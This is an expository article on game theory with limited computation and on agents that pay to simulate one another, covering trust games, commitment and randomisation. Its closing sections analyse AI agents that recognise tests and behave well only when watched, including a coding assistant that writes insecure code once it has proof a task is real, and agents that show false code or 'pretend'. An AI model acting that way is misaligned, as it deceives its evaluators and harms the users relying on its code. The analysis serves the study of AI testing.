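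Cooperation can break down if players want to use less computation. When both players use grim trigger, neither ever carries out the threat to defect, so either could switch to a one-state machine that always cooperates and earn the same payoff. The other player could then defect without being punished. Chen describes a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein in which players simplify their machines whenever this doesn't lower their payoff, and no pair of machines that cooperate forever is an equilibrium. In Chen's own model, players keep the threat because they simplify only if the result is still a Nash equilibrium.

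In some games, the possibility that a player has limited memory can help both players. Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, studied repeated games in which one outcome is better for both players than any other. They assumed that each player sees a small chance that the other is following a fixed strategy with limited memory. The game then has equilibria in which neither player randomises, and all of these give payoffs close to the best outcome. The result doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, because a lone defector does better there than under mutual cooperation.

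Littman and Stone's experiments included a game in which the same outcome is best for both players. Each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets nothing and the defector gets $2. Two of the simplest learners averaged about $1.43 against each other because they often settled on defecting. A player that always cooperated averaged $2.85 against one of these learners, which soon found that cooperating was its best response.

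### When an improvement makes a player worse off

In *I'd Rather Stay Stupid*, Seeman (2013) asks whether a player always gains when computation becomes easier for it. One example turns the game of Chicken into a factoring task in which two players see the same large number. A player gets 1 for factoring the number and 3 if only the other player factors it, but both lose 10 if neither does.

Suppose the first player's computer cannot factor the number, while the second player has a quantum computer that can factor it with no deduction from the payoff. In the only equilibrium, the second player factors the number and gets a payoff of 1, while the first player gets 3. If the first player also had a quantum computer, there would be two more equilibria, and the first player would get only 1 in each. The original equilibrium would still exist, so the first player might still get 3, but could no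 longer count on it.

In another of Seeman's games, an improvement is certain to hurt. The first player chooses a row, the second player chooses a column, and the first player's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | −2, 2 |
| Bottom | 3, 1 | −1, −1 |

Bottom is better for the first player whatever the second does, so the second player chooses left and the first gets 3. Suppose a subsidy adds 2 to the first player's payoffs from top, making them 4 and 0. Top is then better in both columns, so the second player switches to right and the first gets 0. Each of the first player's payoffs rose or stayed the same, but it can no longer make the second player expect bottom.

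Seeman uses the same idea to explain free riding. Two students each earn a point for every question that either of them solves, up to ten. The stronger student can solve all ten, losing 0.1 points for each, but the weaker one would lose more than a point on every question after the seventh. In the only equilibrium, the stronger student does all the work and nets 9, while the weaker does nothing and gets 10. If the weaker student became as strong, there would also be an equilibrium in which that student did all the work and netted 9.

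Economists had already found a similar effect with information. According to Seeman, the statistician David Blackwell showed in the 1950s that extra information never harms a person who decides alone. Later work by Jack Hirshleifer, and by Morton Kamien, Yair Tauman and Shmuel Zamir, showed that it can harm a player in a game with others. Neyman proved in 1991 that this can happen only if the other players know about the information.

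An example of a sale shows why it matters whether the others know. Suppose an item is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound one is worth $80 to the buyer and $60 to the seller, and a faulty one is worth $20 to the buyer and nothing to the seller. If neither can tell which it is, its average value is $50 to the buyer and $30 to the seller, so at a price of $40 each gains $10 on average.

Now suppose the seller's agent can inspect the item and the buyer knows it. The seller won't sell a sound item for less than $60, but it would also sell a faulty one at that price. The buyer won't pay $60 for something worth $50 on average, so only faulty items can be sold. If they sell for $10, the seller gains $10 half the time, or $5 on average, which is half what it gained before. If the buyer doesn't know about the inspection and still offers $40, the seller keeps the sound items, sells the faulty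 ones and gains $20 on average. An agent that can simulate its counterpart can be worse off for having that ability in the same way.

### When the advantage disappears

A limit helps only if the other player knows about it. If the second driver can't see the jammed steering and swerves half the time, the first driver averages $2.25, the same as in the mixed equilibrium without the limit. If the second driver goes straight because it expects the first to swerve, the first driver gets $1 instead of the $1.50 it would have got by swerving.

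The same is true in the earlier sale, where the item is worth $100 to the buyer and costs the seller $60. Suppose the buyer's agent is not authorized to pay more than $65. A seller's agent that knows this does best to accept $65, which gives the buyer $35 of the $40 surplus. But any buyer's agent can claim to have such a limit, whether or not it does. A seller's agent that suspects a bluff may hold out for $80 and lose the sale.

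Players have good reason to pretend to be weaker than they are. In Seeman's example, a school gives pupils a test and puts those who solve at least seven of ten questions in an honours class. Moderately able pupils could pass the honours class, but they prefer the easier regular class, so they stop at six questions, as the slow pupils do. The school never discovers its mistake because it only sees whether honours pupils pass.

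Arrangements that are hard to undo are more convincing than words. The forum review *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* quotes two examples from the book. A firm can hand the debts it is owed to a collection agency so that debtors can no longer reach it with pleas or threats. A severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect a potential victim, because a blackmailer has little to gain from someone who won't dare to pay.

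A stronger reasoner can also commit to a course of action. Littman and Stone's Bully strategy takes almost no computation to run, but they choose its move by working out how the opponent would respond to each option. The advantage therefore comes from commitment, and a weaker reasoner has an edge only if its opponent finds it easier to believe that it can't change course than that a stronger one won't.

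In zero-sum games, even a visible limit doesn't help the weaker reasoner. Seeman's proof covers any two-player game in which the payoffs always add up to the same total. A player's equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees it a certain payoff. If none of the player's payoffs falls, the same strategy still guarantees at least that much, and no equilibrium can give a player less than it can guarantee itself. Gilboa and Samet likewise found that in a repeated zero-sum game, the stronger player can push any finite automaton down to the payoff the automaton can guarantee itself. Fortnow and Whang show that in matching pennies, the time this takes against an automaton that doesn't randomise grows only polynomially with the automaton's size, because the automaton can't reward or punish its opponent.

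A zero-sum contest can stop being zero-sum if computation lowers both players' payoffs. Seeman gives an example in which each player has one action that carries a computation penalty. Removing the first player's penalty reduces its equilibrium payoff from 2.5 to 2, because the second player changes its strategy in response. Seeman shows that this can't happen if only one player's penalty depends on its action.

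Stubbornness also fails against an equally stubborn opponent. In Chicken, Bully beats the other strategies but loses to itself, according to AT&T Labs-Research slides on Littman and Stone's work. Two Bullies crash in every round and get $1 each, although either could have guaranteed itself $1.50 by swerving. Littman and Stone point out that two clever players face a further game of Chicken over who will adapt first, with each trying to put off learning for as long as possible. In the sale, a buyer's agent that insisted on $65 and a seller's agent that insisted on $95 would lose the whole $40 surplus.

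Littman and Stone also tested a less aggressive strategy, Godfather, which swerves as long as its opponent does and otherwise punishes it by going straight. Against a learner that remembered its own last move, Godfather averaged about $2.95, compared with Bully's $3.37. But two Godfathers would both keep swerving and get $3 each.

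## Who gains when one agent can pay to simulate the other?

In Chicken, each driver has to guess whether the other will swerve. An agent with a copy of its counterpart's program can run the copy and find out, if it has enough compute. This may not be a pure advantage, because the counterpart may know about the copy and behave differently as a result. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out what happens when both sides take this into account in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023).

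They start from a game in which two players choose their actions at the same time, and give one of them, the simulator, an extra option. It can pay a cost c, learn exactly which action the other player has chosen, and play a best response to it. If the simulated agent has chosen b, the simulator's payoff is

max u₁(a, b) − c,

where u₁ is its payoff in the original game and the maximum is over its own actions a. The simulated agent gets whatever that response gives it. It pays nothing and doesn't find out whether the simulator looked.

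The cost c represents the computation that a simulation takes. A simulation may use little of a large reasoning budget but exceed a small one. *Games with Espionage*, an earlier economics paper by Solan and Yariv, studied a similar option, in which players can buy noisy information about each other's plans. A simulator can learn more than a spy could, as long as it has the program that the other agent is actually running.

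### Trusting an AI with $100,000

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it earns a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble could instruct the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

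| | Bobble's AI cooperates | Bobble's AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that Alice can't simulate Bobble. If Bobble defects with probability d, trusting it earns her 25(1 − d) − 100d on average, which is negative if d is above 20%. Bobble would always defect against a client who was sure to trust it. So in every equilibrium, Bobble defects at least 20% of the time, Alice walks out, and both get nothing.

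Now Bobble shares part of the AI's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and learn what it will do. She trusts it if it cooperates and walks out if it defects, so her expected payoff is 25(1 − d) − 7, in thousands of dollars.

If Alice simulated every time, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save $7,000 by trusting it blindly instead. But if she always trusted it blindly, Bobble would defect. So in an equilibrium with simulation, both must randomise, and each must leave the other indifferent between its two options.

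Alice is indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly when

25(1 − d) − 7 = 25(1 − d) − 100d,

so Bobble must defect with probability d = 7%. Bobble earns $25,000 from cooperating, whether or not Alice looks. Defecting earns it $150,000 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. If she simulates with probability s, the two are equal when 150(1 − s) = 25, so s = 5/6. Alice trusts blindly the remaining sixth of the time.

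Her expected gain is 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25, or $16,250, and Bobble's is $25,000. Both would have had nothing without simulation.

Bobble, the simulated AI, does better than Alice. It earns as much as it would from cooperating every time, while she ends up $8,750 short of her half of the profit. On average, about $5,830 of that shortfall goes to the programmer, $1,750 is profit she misses because Bobble wasn't going to cooperate, and $1,170 comes from the rare occasions when she trusts Bobble blindly and it takes her savings.

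Simulation makes a deal possible here but doesn't guarantee one, because the equilibrium without a deal still exists. If Alice expects Bobble to defect more than 72% of the time, even simulating would lose her money on average. She therefore walks out without simulating, and Bobble has no reason to change its plans.

### What a simulation is worth

Kovařík and colleagues define the value of information of simulation as the difference between two averages. The first is what the simulator would get by seeing each of the other player's actions before responding. The second is the most it could get by choosing its response without looking. If the simulated agent plays action b with probability p(b), the value is

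V = Σ p(b) max u₁(a, b) − max Σ p(b) u₁(a, b),

where both maxima are over the simulator's actions a.

In the trust game, Alice's best choice without simulating is to trust Bobble, as long as the probability d that it defects is at most 20%. Simulating then saves her $100,000 whenever Bobble was going to defect, so the value of a simulation, in thousands of dollars, is V = 100d. A simulation costs $7,000, so Alice breaks even when Bobble defects 7% of the time.

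A simulation must be worth exactly c to Alice, because she would always simulate if it were worth more and never simulate if it were worth less. In any game, if one agent simulates only some of the time, the other must be just unpredictable enough to make a simulation worth c.

If Bobble defects more than 20% of the time, Alice would walk out without a simulation, so V = 25(1 − d) thousand dollars. This value peaks at $20,000, when d is 20%, and falls to zero if Bobble is certain to defect. Alice would therefore never pay more than $20,000 for a simulation, although she has $100,000 at stake.

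The next table shows the equilibrium with the most trust at several costs. A negative cost means that somebody pays Alice to simulate.

| Cost of simulating | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice's gain | Bobble's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −$1,000 | never | always | $26,000 | $25,000 |
| $1,000 | 1% of the time | 5/6 of the time | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% of the time | 5/6 of the time | $16,250 | $25,000 |
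| $15,000 | 15% of the time | 5/6 of the time | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| $25,000 | at least 20% of the time | never | $0 | $0 |

Alice doesn't simulate more often when simulation gets cheaper. Her simulation rate has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on what she pays her programmer. The rate depends on how much Bobble could gain by defecting. If that gain were only $50,000, Alice would need to simulate only half the time. A lower simulation cost makes Bobble defect less often, because fewer defections are enough to make simulating worthwhile.

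Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in any game. A finite number of breakpoints divides the possible simulation costs c into intervals. Within each interval, the simulator can keep the same strategy while the simulated agent's probabilities change linearly with c.

The simulated agent's payoff is then the same throughout the interval. Bobble gains $25,000 if sharing its code brings the cost below $20,000, but nothing from reducing the cost further. Alice gains $1,250 for every $1,000 the cost falls, because the AI also defects less. A larger reasoning budget can therefore benefit the simulator without reducing its counterpart's payoff.

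### When both gain

Both players gained in the trust game because Bobble would have benefited from committing to an action in advance. If it had to choose its AI's action publicly before Alice decided, it would choose to cooperate, she would trust it, and each would get $25,000. Kovařík and colleagues call a game a generalised trust game if the simulated agent's best public commitment to a single action leaves both players better off than any equilibrium of the original game.

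They prove that if c is low enough in such a game, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without it. In this equilibrium, the simulated agent usually plays the action it would have committed to. It deviates just often enough to make simulation worth its cost, so the deviations become rarer as c falls. The theorem assumes that when several responses to an action are equally good for the simulator, they all give the simulated agent the same payoff.

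Public commitment is a good guide to the effects of simulation in other games too. If somebody subsidises simulation, the simulator always uses it, so the simulated agent is in effect moving first in public. This can help both players, as in Littman and Stone's game where both do best by cooperating. Without simulation, they can get stuck defecting for $1 each. An agent that expects to be simulated can safely cooperate, because the other player's best response is to cooperate too, and both get $3.

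### When only the simulator gains

In a zero-sum game, the simulated agent gains nothing from being predictable. Suppose the matcher in matching pennies can simulate the mismatcher for 40 cents. The matcher then wins $1 every round and keeps 60 cents after paying for the simulation. The mismatcher can't protect itself by flipping a fair coin, because in this model the simulator learns how the coin landed.

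The mismatcher loses $1 a round whenever simulation costs less than $1. If simulation costs 90 cents, the simulator gains only 10 cents a round after paying for computation, so the weaker side can lose far more than the stronger side gains.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every zero-sum game, whatever simulation costs, the simulator gets at least the value of the original game and the simulated agent gets at most its equilibrium payoff in that game. The simulator can always skip the simulation and play as it would in the original game. When it does simulate, its best response also minimizes the other agent's payoff, since one player's gain is the other's loss.

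One example is an unfair guessing game. The simulated agent picks a whole number from 1 to N, and the simulator wins $1 from it by guessing the number and otherwise pays it $1. If N is 100, the simulator loses an average of 98 cents a round without simulation. Simulating guarantees a $1 win, so the simulator would pay up to $1.98 to do it. If simulation costs $1.50, the simulator still loses 50 cents a round, while its opponent goes from winning an average of 98 cents to losing $1.

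### When the simulator loses

Being able to simulate the other player can also leave the simulator worse off, even if simulating is free. Kovařík and colleagues show this with a "commitment game" in which the first player is the simulator.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the second player does better by choosing left, whatever the first player does. The first player therefore expects left, chooses bottom and gets 2, while the second player gets 1.

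If the first player is going to simulate, its response depends on the second player's choice. It responds to left with bottom, which gives the second player 1, and to right with top, which gives the second player 2. The second player therefore chooses right, and the first player gets 1 instead of 2.

When simulation is free, the old equilibrium still exists but is fragile. If there is any chance that the second player will choose right by mistake, simulating is better than choosing bottom blindly. With a subsidy of 0.1 for each simulation, the first player always simulates and the old equilibrium disappears. The first player then ends up with 1.1, including the subsidy, which is still less than 2. It would like to promise not to simulate, but the second player would have no reason to believe that promise.

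Something similar can happen in the earlier sale between the $60 seller and the $100 buyer. Suppose the seller makes a single offer in whole dollars. If the owner of the buyer's agent never considered simulation and set the agent's limit at $95, a seller that simulates the agent will find the limit and charge $95. But an owner who is sure that the seller will simulate the agent can set the limit at $61. The seller will then charge $61, because the simulation proves that the limit is real, and the buyer will keep $39 of the $40 surplus.

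Who gains from the simulation thus depends on whether the simulated side expected it. *Entry and Espionage with Noisy Signals* (2014) reaches the same conclusion about a firm that spies on an established rival before deciding whether to enter its market. It found that if both firms know how accurate the spying system is, the rival benefits from the spying, and the spy is worse off with a relatively accurate system. If only the spy knows the accuracy, the spy benefits from an accurate one.

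The simulated agent's advantage may also be less secure than the commitment game suggests. Morgan and Vardy (2013) found that in many standard models of competition between firms, even a small cost of observing the first mover's action removes the whole benefit of moving first. The commitment game shows how this can happen. If the second player were certain to choose right, the first player could save the cost of looking and choose top. The second player would then switch to left and get 3.

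The simulated agent can keep its advantage in the commitment game only by staying slightly unpredictable. When simulation costs 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the simulated agent chooses left 5% of the time and the simulator runs the simulation half the time. The simulator gets 0.95 and the simulated agent gets 2. But the original equilibrium also exists at this cost, and in it nobody simulates and the first player gets 2.

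In games with several equilibria, the effect of simulation depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached. In Chicken, a driver who knows that the other will simulate them can safely go straight, because the simulator will foresee this and swerve. With Littman and Stone's payoffs, the simulator then gets $1.50, when it might have got $3.50 or $2.25 in the other equilibria.

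Simulation can also help players avoid a bad equilibrium. Suppose two friends want to meet but prefer different cafés. Each gets 2 at their own favourite, 1 at the other's, and nothing if they miss each other. If both randomise in equilibrium, they often miss each other and average only 2/3. If one friend always simulates the other, they meet at the other's favourite café, and the simulator is sure of getting 1.

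### When both lose

Simulation reveals secrets as well as intentions. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, the first player proposes a joint business that would earn each partner 100. If the second player agrees, it puts its share in an account with a four-letter password. The first player can then leave the account alone or try to guess the password. A right guess gives the first player 200 and the second −10. A wrong one sends the first player to jail, for a payoff of −999, and gives the second 123. (The paper cites research on schadenfreude at this point.)

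The second player chooses one of 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation the first player doesn't try to guess it, and both players get 100. If the first player can simulate that choice for less than 100, it gains more by stealing than by being honest. The second player foresees this and refuses to do business, so both get nothing. Both would prefer simulation to be too expensive to use.

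The loss comes from the simulator's ability to steal, even though no theft or exploitation takes place. A promise not to steal would be hard to believe, so an agent that wants partners may have to show that it cannot read their secrets.

Sometimes both players prefer an intermediate simulation cost. Suppose Alice can walk out or trust Bob. If she trusts him, Bob chooses between the joint business and the unfair guessing game, which is now played for 150 and has so many numbers that Alice has almost no chance of guessing right. In the business, a successful theft gives Alice 200 and leaves Bob with roughly nothing.

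If Alice can't simulate Bob, he would choose the guessing game, so she walks out and both get nothing. If simulation is free, she would win the guessing game and steal from the business, so Bob walks out and both again get nothing.

When simulation costs 101, it is worth buying as protection against the guessing game, in which Alice would lose 150. It isn't worth buying just to steal, because theft raises her payoff by only 100. In the resulting equilibrium, Alice simulates a quarter of the time and otherwise trusts Bob and behaves honestly. Bob nearly always chooses the business, which gives him an average payoff of 100 × 3/4 = 75 because Alice steals his share when she simulates. The guessing game would give him the same average, 150 × 3/4 − 150 × 1/4 = 75.

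Alice's payoff is close to 100. To keep her indifferent, Bob must choose the guessing game about once in 200 times (the paper gives once in 400, but its payoffs imply once in 200). By the same arithmetic, an equilibrium of this kind exists at any cost between 100 and 180.

Bob would gain if cheating exposed him to a larger loss. If he lost 300 instead of 150 when Alice guessed right, she would need to simulate only one time in seven to keep him honest. She would then steal from him less often, and his average payoff would rise from 75 to about 86.

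### Telling in advance whether simulation will help

These examples are small enough to solve by hand. For games in general, Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is co-NP-hard to tell whether simulation creates a new equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the original game. No algorithm can answer this question quickly for all games unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

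The proof builds on a problem that computer scientists already knew to be hard, which is telling whether a given game has an equilibrium that gives the first player a payoff of more than some amount x. Suppose two players first vote on whether to play that game, with payoffs set so that both vote to play if there is no simulation. If the first player simulates the second, the second does better to vote against playing, knowing that the first will do the same. The first player then gets exactly x, and the second gets more than it could have got from the game. Simulation is therefore good for both only if the game has no equilibrium that gives the first player more than x. Anyone who could always tell whether simulation helps could also solve the original problem.

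The hard cases depend on special patterns in the payoffs. If the payoffs are random numbers, so that no two are equal, and simulation is cheap enough, each player uses at most two actions in any equilibrium. A computer can then find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. Cheap simulation makes most games easier to solve, but to know whether it makes the players better off, we still need to know what they would have done without it.

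### When both agents can read each other's code

In a program equilibrium, both players can inspect each other's programs. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that this makes cooperation possible even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. A player that submits anything else meets defection, so neither gains by switching. Similar programs can support any payoffs that the players could reach with mixed strategies, provided that each gets at least what the other could hold it down to. Comparing two files takes hardly any computation, so a larger reasoning budget is no advantage here. But changing a single character ends the cooperation, so Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed programs that simulate each other. One of them cooperates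 immediately with a small probability and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies what it does. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. Language models can compare strategies by meaning instead of by text. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, had a language model read pairs of strategies written in plain English and decide whether one player would share its money with the other. Of nine strategies, the most successful shared with exactly those that would share with it, and the one that never shared came last.

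### What the model takes for granted

Kovařík and colleagues assume that simulation is always accurate, but predictions from code can be wrong. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked language models to read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and say whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right about 88% of the time, and models did worse on programs that randomise. Those models are now old, and running a program is more reliable than reading it, but occasional errors can still matter. If Alice's simulation missed more than one defection in six, Bobble would average more than $25,000 by defecting even if she simulated every time, so it would always defect and Alice would go back to walking out.

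The simulator also learns the outcome of any randomising, not just the probabilities. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025) found that the theorem about generalised trust games can fail if simulation reveals only the probabilities.

Another assumption is that the simulator always plays a best response to what it has learned and never carries out a threat. The result in the commitment game depends on this assumption. If the simulator could commit to choosing bottom whatever the simulation showed, the second player would get 0 from right and 1 from left, so it would go back to left and the simulator would get 2. A stronger agent that can both simulate and commit to its responses may therefore avoid the losses that the model predicts.

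In this model, only one agent can simulate the other. If both could, a full simulation of one agent would have to include that agent's simulation of the other, and so on without end.

The simulator must also run the same agent it will later deal with. Bobble could give Alice fake source code, or change the AI after she has tested it. An honest company might still refuse to share its code because it contains trade secrets.

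Finally, the simulated agent must be unable to tell a simulation from a real interaction, or at least to act on the difference. Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to ensure as AI agents grow more capable. An AI that recognised Alice's sandbox could cooperate there and defect once it had her savings. She would then lose $107,000, including the $7,000 she had paid for the test.

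## What if the simulated agent can randomise, hide or recognise the test?

A simulator that learns its counterpart's exact move wins every round of matching pennies, even if the counterpart chooses by flipping a fair coin. Few real simulators will learn that much, because a copy of a program reproduces its reasoning but not the result of a coin that the original will flip later on hardware the simulator doesn't control. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík and colleagues therefore analyse a simulator that gives up a fixed amount of payoff to simulate and learns only the probabilities of the other agent's actions.

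### Learning the odds but not the move

Suppose Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors for him, and Alice can simulate it. If the robot picks each move with probability 1/3 when the game starts, Alice learns only those probabilities from the simulation and wins no more often than she would without it. If Bob instead rolls a die at home and sends a robot that can only play the move he rolled, Alice learns the move from the simulation and wins. Each move is equally likely in both cases, but Bob is safe only if the robot randomises after Alice has copied it. A pseudorandom generator would also protect him, as long as the copy doesn't contain the seed.

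In a zero-sum game, this is all the protection the simulated agent needs. The mismatcher who flips a fair coin breaks even again.

When a deal depends on trust, the same secrecy can ruin it. In the paper's main example, Alice can lend Bob $100,000 to invest. Bob's robot then either cooperates, which earns each of them $20,000, or defects and keeps her money. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

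| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A simulation costs $2,000. If it revealed the exact move, there would be an equilibrium worth $17,600 to Alice and $20,000 to Bob, for the same reasons as in the game with Bobble. But Alice learns only the rate x at which the robot cooperates. Trusting it earns her an average of

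20x − 100(1 − x) = 120x − 100

thousand dollars, which is positive when x is above 100/120, or 83.3%.

Bob might start with a robot that always cooperates. He would earn more with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice won't walk out over a 1% risk. The same argument applies at 98% and below. At 85%, Alice's average gain from trusting is $2,000, which just covers the cost of the simulation. But she has already paid that cost when she sees the result, so she would trust a robot at 84% too. Bob stops at 83.3%, where Alice's average gain from trusting is zero and his gain from her trust is $33,300.

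Alice can foresee this. No robot that Bob would want to send can earn her more than zero after a simulation, and the simulation costs $2,000, so she never simulates. Bob does best against a client who never simulates by sending a robot that always defects. Alice therefore walks out and both get nothing. Bob would have been better off with a robot that couldn't randomise.

### How partial trust rescues the deal

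The deal becomes possible again if Alice can trust Bob a little. Suppose she can register the business in a country with higher taxes and safer banks. This halves the profit but limits what the robot can steal to $25,000. The robot can't tell which arrangement she has chosen.

| | Alice walks out | Alice trusts it partially | Alice trusts it fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 20, 20 |
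| Robot defects | 0, 0 | −25, 25 | −100, 100 |

Partial trust earns Alice 10x − 25(1 − x) = 35x − 25. Full trust is at least as good when

120x − 100 ≥ 35x − 25,

so the robot must cooperate at least 75/85 of the time, or 88.2%. (The paper prints 88.3% here and 83.5% for the earlier threshold.)

Bob now has a reason to stop at 88.2%. A robot at that rate gets full trust after a simulation and earns him $29,400 on average. If he goes lower, Alice switches to partial trust, and he can earn at most $14,300 from a robot she would still accept. At 88.2%, Alice gains $5,900 before paying for the simulation.

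Alice could earn the same $5,900 without simulating, by choosing partial trust blindly, so she needs another reason to simulate. Bob gives her one by occasionally sending a robot that always defects. Simulating that robot saves her $25,000, so if Bob sends it 8% of the time, a simulation is worth exactly $2,000 to her on average. Alice simulates 31% of the time and otherwise trusts Bob partially, which leaves him indifferent between his two robots. On average, she nets about $3,400 and he nets about $17,200, whereas both would get nothing without simulation.

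Alice can simulate, yet Bob gains five times as much as she does. Such an equilibrium exists at any simulation cost below about $4,760. As the cost falls towards zero, Alice's gain rises to $5,900 and Bob's doesn't change.

Lending Bob half as much money would not work as a form of partial trust. Alice would stand to gain $10,000 or lose $50,000, which gives the same 83.3% threshold for lending as the full loan, so Bob could still push her expected gain down to zero. Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap simulation helps both players if some lower level of trust offers the simulator a better ratio of gain to loss than full trust does. In this example, partial trust offers a gain of $10,000 against a loss of $25,000, while full trust offers $20,000 against $100,000. The theorem also requires that the simulated agent value full trust enough not to settle for less.

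### Reactions, meeting places and secrets

Alice must also be able to hide her choice from the robot. If the robot could see it, Bob could program the robot to cooperate 83.3% of the time under full trust and always defect under partial trust. Alice would again gain nothing from either, so she would stop simulating.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result for games in which the simulated agent sees the simulator's move before choosing its own, and never picks a reply when another would be better for both. In these games, simulation that reveals only probabilities creates no equilibrium that is better for both players than every equilibrium without simulation. The simulated agent can respond harshly to every move but one and make that one barely acceptable to the simulator, which leaves the simulator no gain to justify simulating. The first trust game has this form,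 since the robot acts only if Alice has trusted it. So does much bargaining, because an agent reads an offer before replying to it.

Simulation is more useful when the players also have to coordinate. In another of the paper's examples, Alice and a robot, Bob, each choose one of two ventures or opt out. Opting out gives a payoff of 1, and choosing different ventures gives 0. If they choose the same venture, each gets 20 by cooperating, but if Bob defects, he gets 40 and Alice loses 99. Alice can still withdraw after they choose the same venture, which gives her 9 in the first venture or 10 in the second, but Bob then loses 99.

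Without simulation, Bob would defect and Alice would walk out, so both opt out and get 1 each. With simulation, Bob's robot has to cooperate about 91% of the time in the first venture and 92% in the second to keep Alice from leaving. Alice prefers the second venture and Bob slightly prefers the first. In equilibrium, Bob usually chooses the second but sometimes the first, and Alice simulates the robot to find out which one to join. If a simulation costs 0.9, Bob chooses the first venture 10% of the time. Alice gets 9 and Bob gets about 21.7.

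In other games, both players gain because the simulation doesn't reveal the exact move. Exact simulation ruined the joint business with the password-protected account because Alice could have read the password and robbed the account. If Bob's robot instead draws the password at random after Alice has copied the robot, she can check that it is honest without learning the password. Kovařík and colleagues use this idea to construct games in which both players benefit if simulation reveals the probabilities, but not if it reveals the exact move.

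None of these results guarantees a deal. When the simulator can learn only probabilities, every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, including the one in which Alice walks out. Telling whether this kind of simulation adds a better equilibrium is NP-hard in general, and the same question is computationally hard for exact simulation.

The model gives Alice the exact probabilities for a fixed fee. A simulator that had to estimate them by running a copy would need about 550 runs to tell an 83.3% robot from an 88.2% one with a 5% chance of error either way. A larger reasoning budget makes the estimate more accurate, but it can't reveal a move that the robot hasn't drawn yet.

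### Hidden and false code

The simulated agent's owner can raise or lower the cost of simulating it. Kovařík and colleagues point out that an adversary might keep its robot's design secret or make it hard to analyse, while someone who wants to be trusted might simplify the design or help pay for the inspection.

In matching pennies with exact simulation, the mismatcher would pay almost $1 a round to raise the cost of a simulation above $1 and stop losing every time. In the partial-trust game, Bob gains $17,200 if the cost falls below $4,760 and nothing more if it falls further, so he should make his code just cheap enough for Alice to inspect. He probably couldn't bring the cost down to zero anyway, because Alice would be tempted to inspect carelessly and keep part of any subsidy.

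Bob could also show Alice one program and run another. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began rejecting them several months after a firmware update. HP had programmed the delay, which made the change harder to detect.

Alice's suspicion of a switch hurts Bob even if he is honest. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that he will run a thieving robot whatever code he shows her. To reach the 88.2% overall chance of cooperation needed for her full trust, he must show her a robot that cooperates 98% of the time. If she thinks the chance of a switch is above 11.8%, he cannot earn her full trust with any code.

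Genuine code can also mislead Alice if she doesn't understand what it does. The paper on AI testing models this with an action called "pretend", the action that benefits an agent with bad aims most without any risk of detection. For example, Bob's robot might put Alice's money into funds that pay Bob a hidden commission. She could watch every trade in a simulation and see nothing wrong. An agent with this option has no reason to behave honestly, since pretending looks the same and benefits it more. Running the simulation again doesn't help Alice, because she needs to get better at checking what she has already seen.

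### Agents that recognise a simulation

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and ran in a cleaner mode during them. An AI agent that recognises simulations could do something similar. To see how much this matters, Kovařík and colleagues consider a company that tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and, if it never catches the assistant writing insecure code, uses it 10,000 times. Suppose the assistant's payoff is 1 for each piece of insecure code it writes in real use, and zero otherwise.

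An assistant that always recognises a test will pass all 1,000 and then write insecure code 10,000 times, so the tests are useless. An assistant that can never tell the difference has to write insecure code with the same probability p throughout. Its expected payoff is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p,

which is highest when p is 1/1,001. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it writes insecure code about ten times. Keeping the assistant in doubt thus reduces the expected number of insecure programs from 10,000 to fewer than four.

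Even a slight ability to recognise real tasks undoes much of this. Suppose nothing in a test reveals that it is a test, but a few real tasks contain proof that they are real. The assistant can write insecure code only when it has proof, and secure code otherwise. With the numbers above, this is its best policy if at least one real task in 1,001 contains proof. It then passes every test and still writes insecure code at least ten times. Adding tests doesn't help, because it gives the assistant even more reason to wait for proof.

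The opposite happens if tests often contain clues that they are tests and real tasks rarely do. The assistant then treats the absence of clues as a sign that the task is real, and may write insecure code whenever it sees none. A test without clues can detect this behaviour.

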